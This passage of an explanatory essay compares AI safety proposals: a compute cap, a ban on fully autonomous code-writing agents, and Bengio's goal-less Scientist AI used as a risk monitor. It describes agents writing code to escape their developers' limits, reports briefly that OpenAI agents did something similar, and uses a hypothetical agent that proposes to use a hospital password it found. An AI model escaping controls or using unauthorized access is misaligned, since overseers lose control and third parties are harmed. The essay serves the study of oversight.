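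Above these tiers, a hard cap would bar anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations, or running one at more than 10²⁰ operations per second, until an international agreement lifted the limit. By Aguirre's rough conversion, that speed takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If a developer used a large model to train a small one, the small model's total would include the computing used for the large one, so a company could not get round the cap by shrinking a forbidden model.

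A cap is much easier to check than a rule about general agents, because inspectors can count operations without judging what a system is for. But it gets weaker over time. Aguirre cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that also held for the most capable AI, the computing needed would fall almost a hundredfold in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98). To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would then have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU already presumes a systemic risk.

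When Aguirre wrote the essay in March 2025, 10²⁷ operations was more than any developer had used. The newest models may have passed that number since. If so, the cap would remove existing products from the market as well as prevent new ones. He acknowledges that his plan looks much like nationalising computing, and that a cap alone probably won't prevent general agents powerful enough to disrupt society.

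Aguirre presents the plan as his own opinion, not the position of the Future of Life Institute. The campaign site *Keep The Future Human* calls its measures "politically feasible", but their feasibility depends heavily on the US government. In Aguirre's example of how the plan might work, the US government first asks companies to stop any training run above the cap, but President Trump has said the country won't be putting on the brakes.

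### A ceiling on autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels of AI agent by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, in order, the model chooses between two paths, chooses a tool and its settings, and decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes new code and runs it. They call this a fully autonomous agent and argue that nobody should develop one.

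Their reason is that developers control all the code available to an agent at the four lower levels and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code can create a way out that its developers never imagined. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026 at Hugging Face, where all four authors worked when they wrote the paper.

The rule would cover different systems from a services-only rule. The drug company could give its agent fixed functions for email, payments and contracts and let it choose among them for eighteen months, and the agent would stay below the highest level. A programming assistant that repairs a fault, runs the result and stops after ten minutes might reach that level. The paper is not entirely clear, because its list of levels mentions any agent that creates and runs code, but elsewhere the objection is to code "beyond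 predefined constraints". On the second reading, the assistant would be lawful inside a sealed test environment.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) accepts that autonomy can make a system more helpful and efficient, but finds no clear benefit in full autonomy. That finding is harder to defend now that Anthropic's engineers have become much more productive with a model that runs its own code. Supporters of general AI argue that it could help with hunger and climate change and bring large economic gains, but the paper argues that people should keep some control even over such a system. It calls for reliable ways to override agents and to verify that they stay within their limits, but doesn't propose penalties or a treaty. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) makes much the same demand in its title.

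### An AI without goals

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI becomes a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, the means to act and goals of its own. Their proposed Scientist AI would be highly intelligent but have no goals and hardly any means to act. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by giving the probability that a statement is true, with no memory of earlier questions. People could use the system to plan experiments, including clinical trials.

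It could also check what an AI agent wants to do. Suppose the drug company's agent finds a hospital password in a shared document and proposes to use it. There is a 70% chance that the hospital shared the password deliberately, in which case using it does harm 1% of the time. There is a 30% chance that someone left it there by mistake, in which case the figure is 90%. These numbers are invented. The overall chance of harm is:

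0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.277

An AI that relied only on the more likely explanation would estimate a 1% risk and might allow the action. A Scientist AI would weigh both explanations, estimate a risk of about 28%, and block the action if the company's limit was, say, 5%.

The proposal forbids nothing, and it accepts narrow agents such as self-driving cars. A law that allowed powerful general AI only in this form would come closest to a services-only world. The drug company's agent would be illegal, but the company could still get its trial plan. The law would also have to forbid people from turning the system back into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could easily do this by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do next to reach a goal and having other software carry out the answers. They conclude that society needs laws and international treaties as well as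 technical solutions.

The design is far from proven. At the time of the proposal, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems, with networks much smaller than the leading models. A Scientist AI that guards an agent must be at least as capable as that agent, which could make it expensive to build. In July 2026, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, announced a mathematical argument for the safety of an AI that makes honest predictions without goals.

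Waters (2025) reports in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* that Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. The donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Future of Life Institute. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which would be until about the end of 2026. LawZero later announced that a grant from the Gates Foundation had brought the total to more than $35 million. Aguirre puts yearly investment in advancing AI at hundreds of billions of dollars, and even $200 billion would be more than five thousand times LawZero's total.
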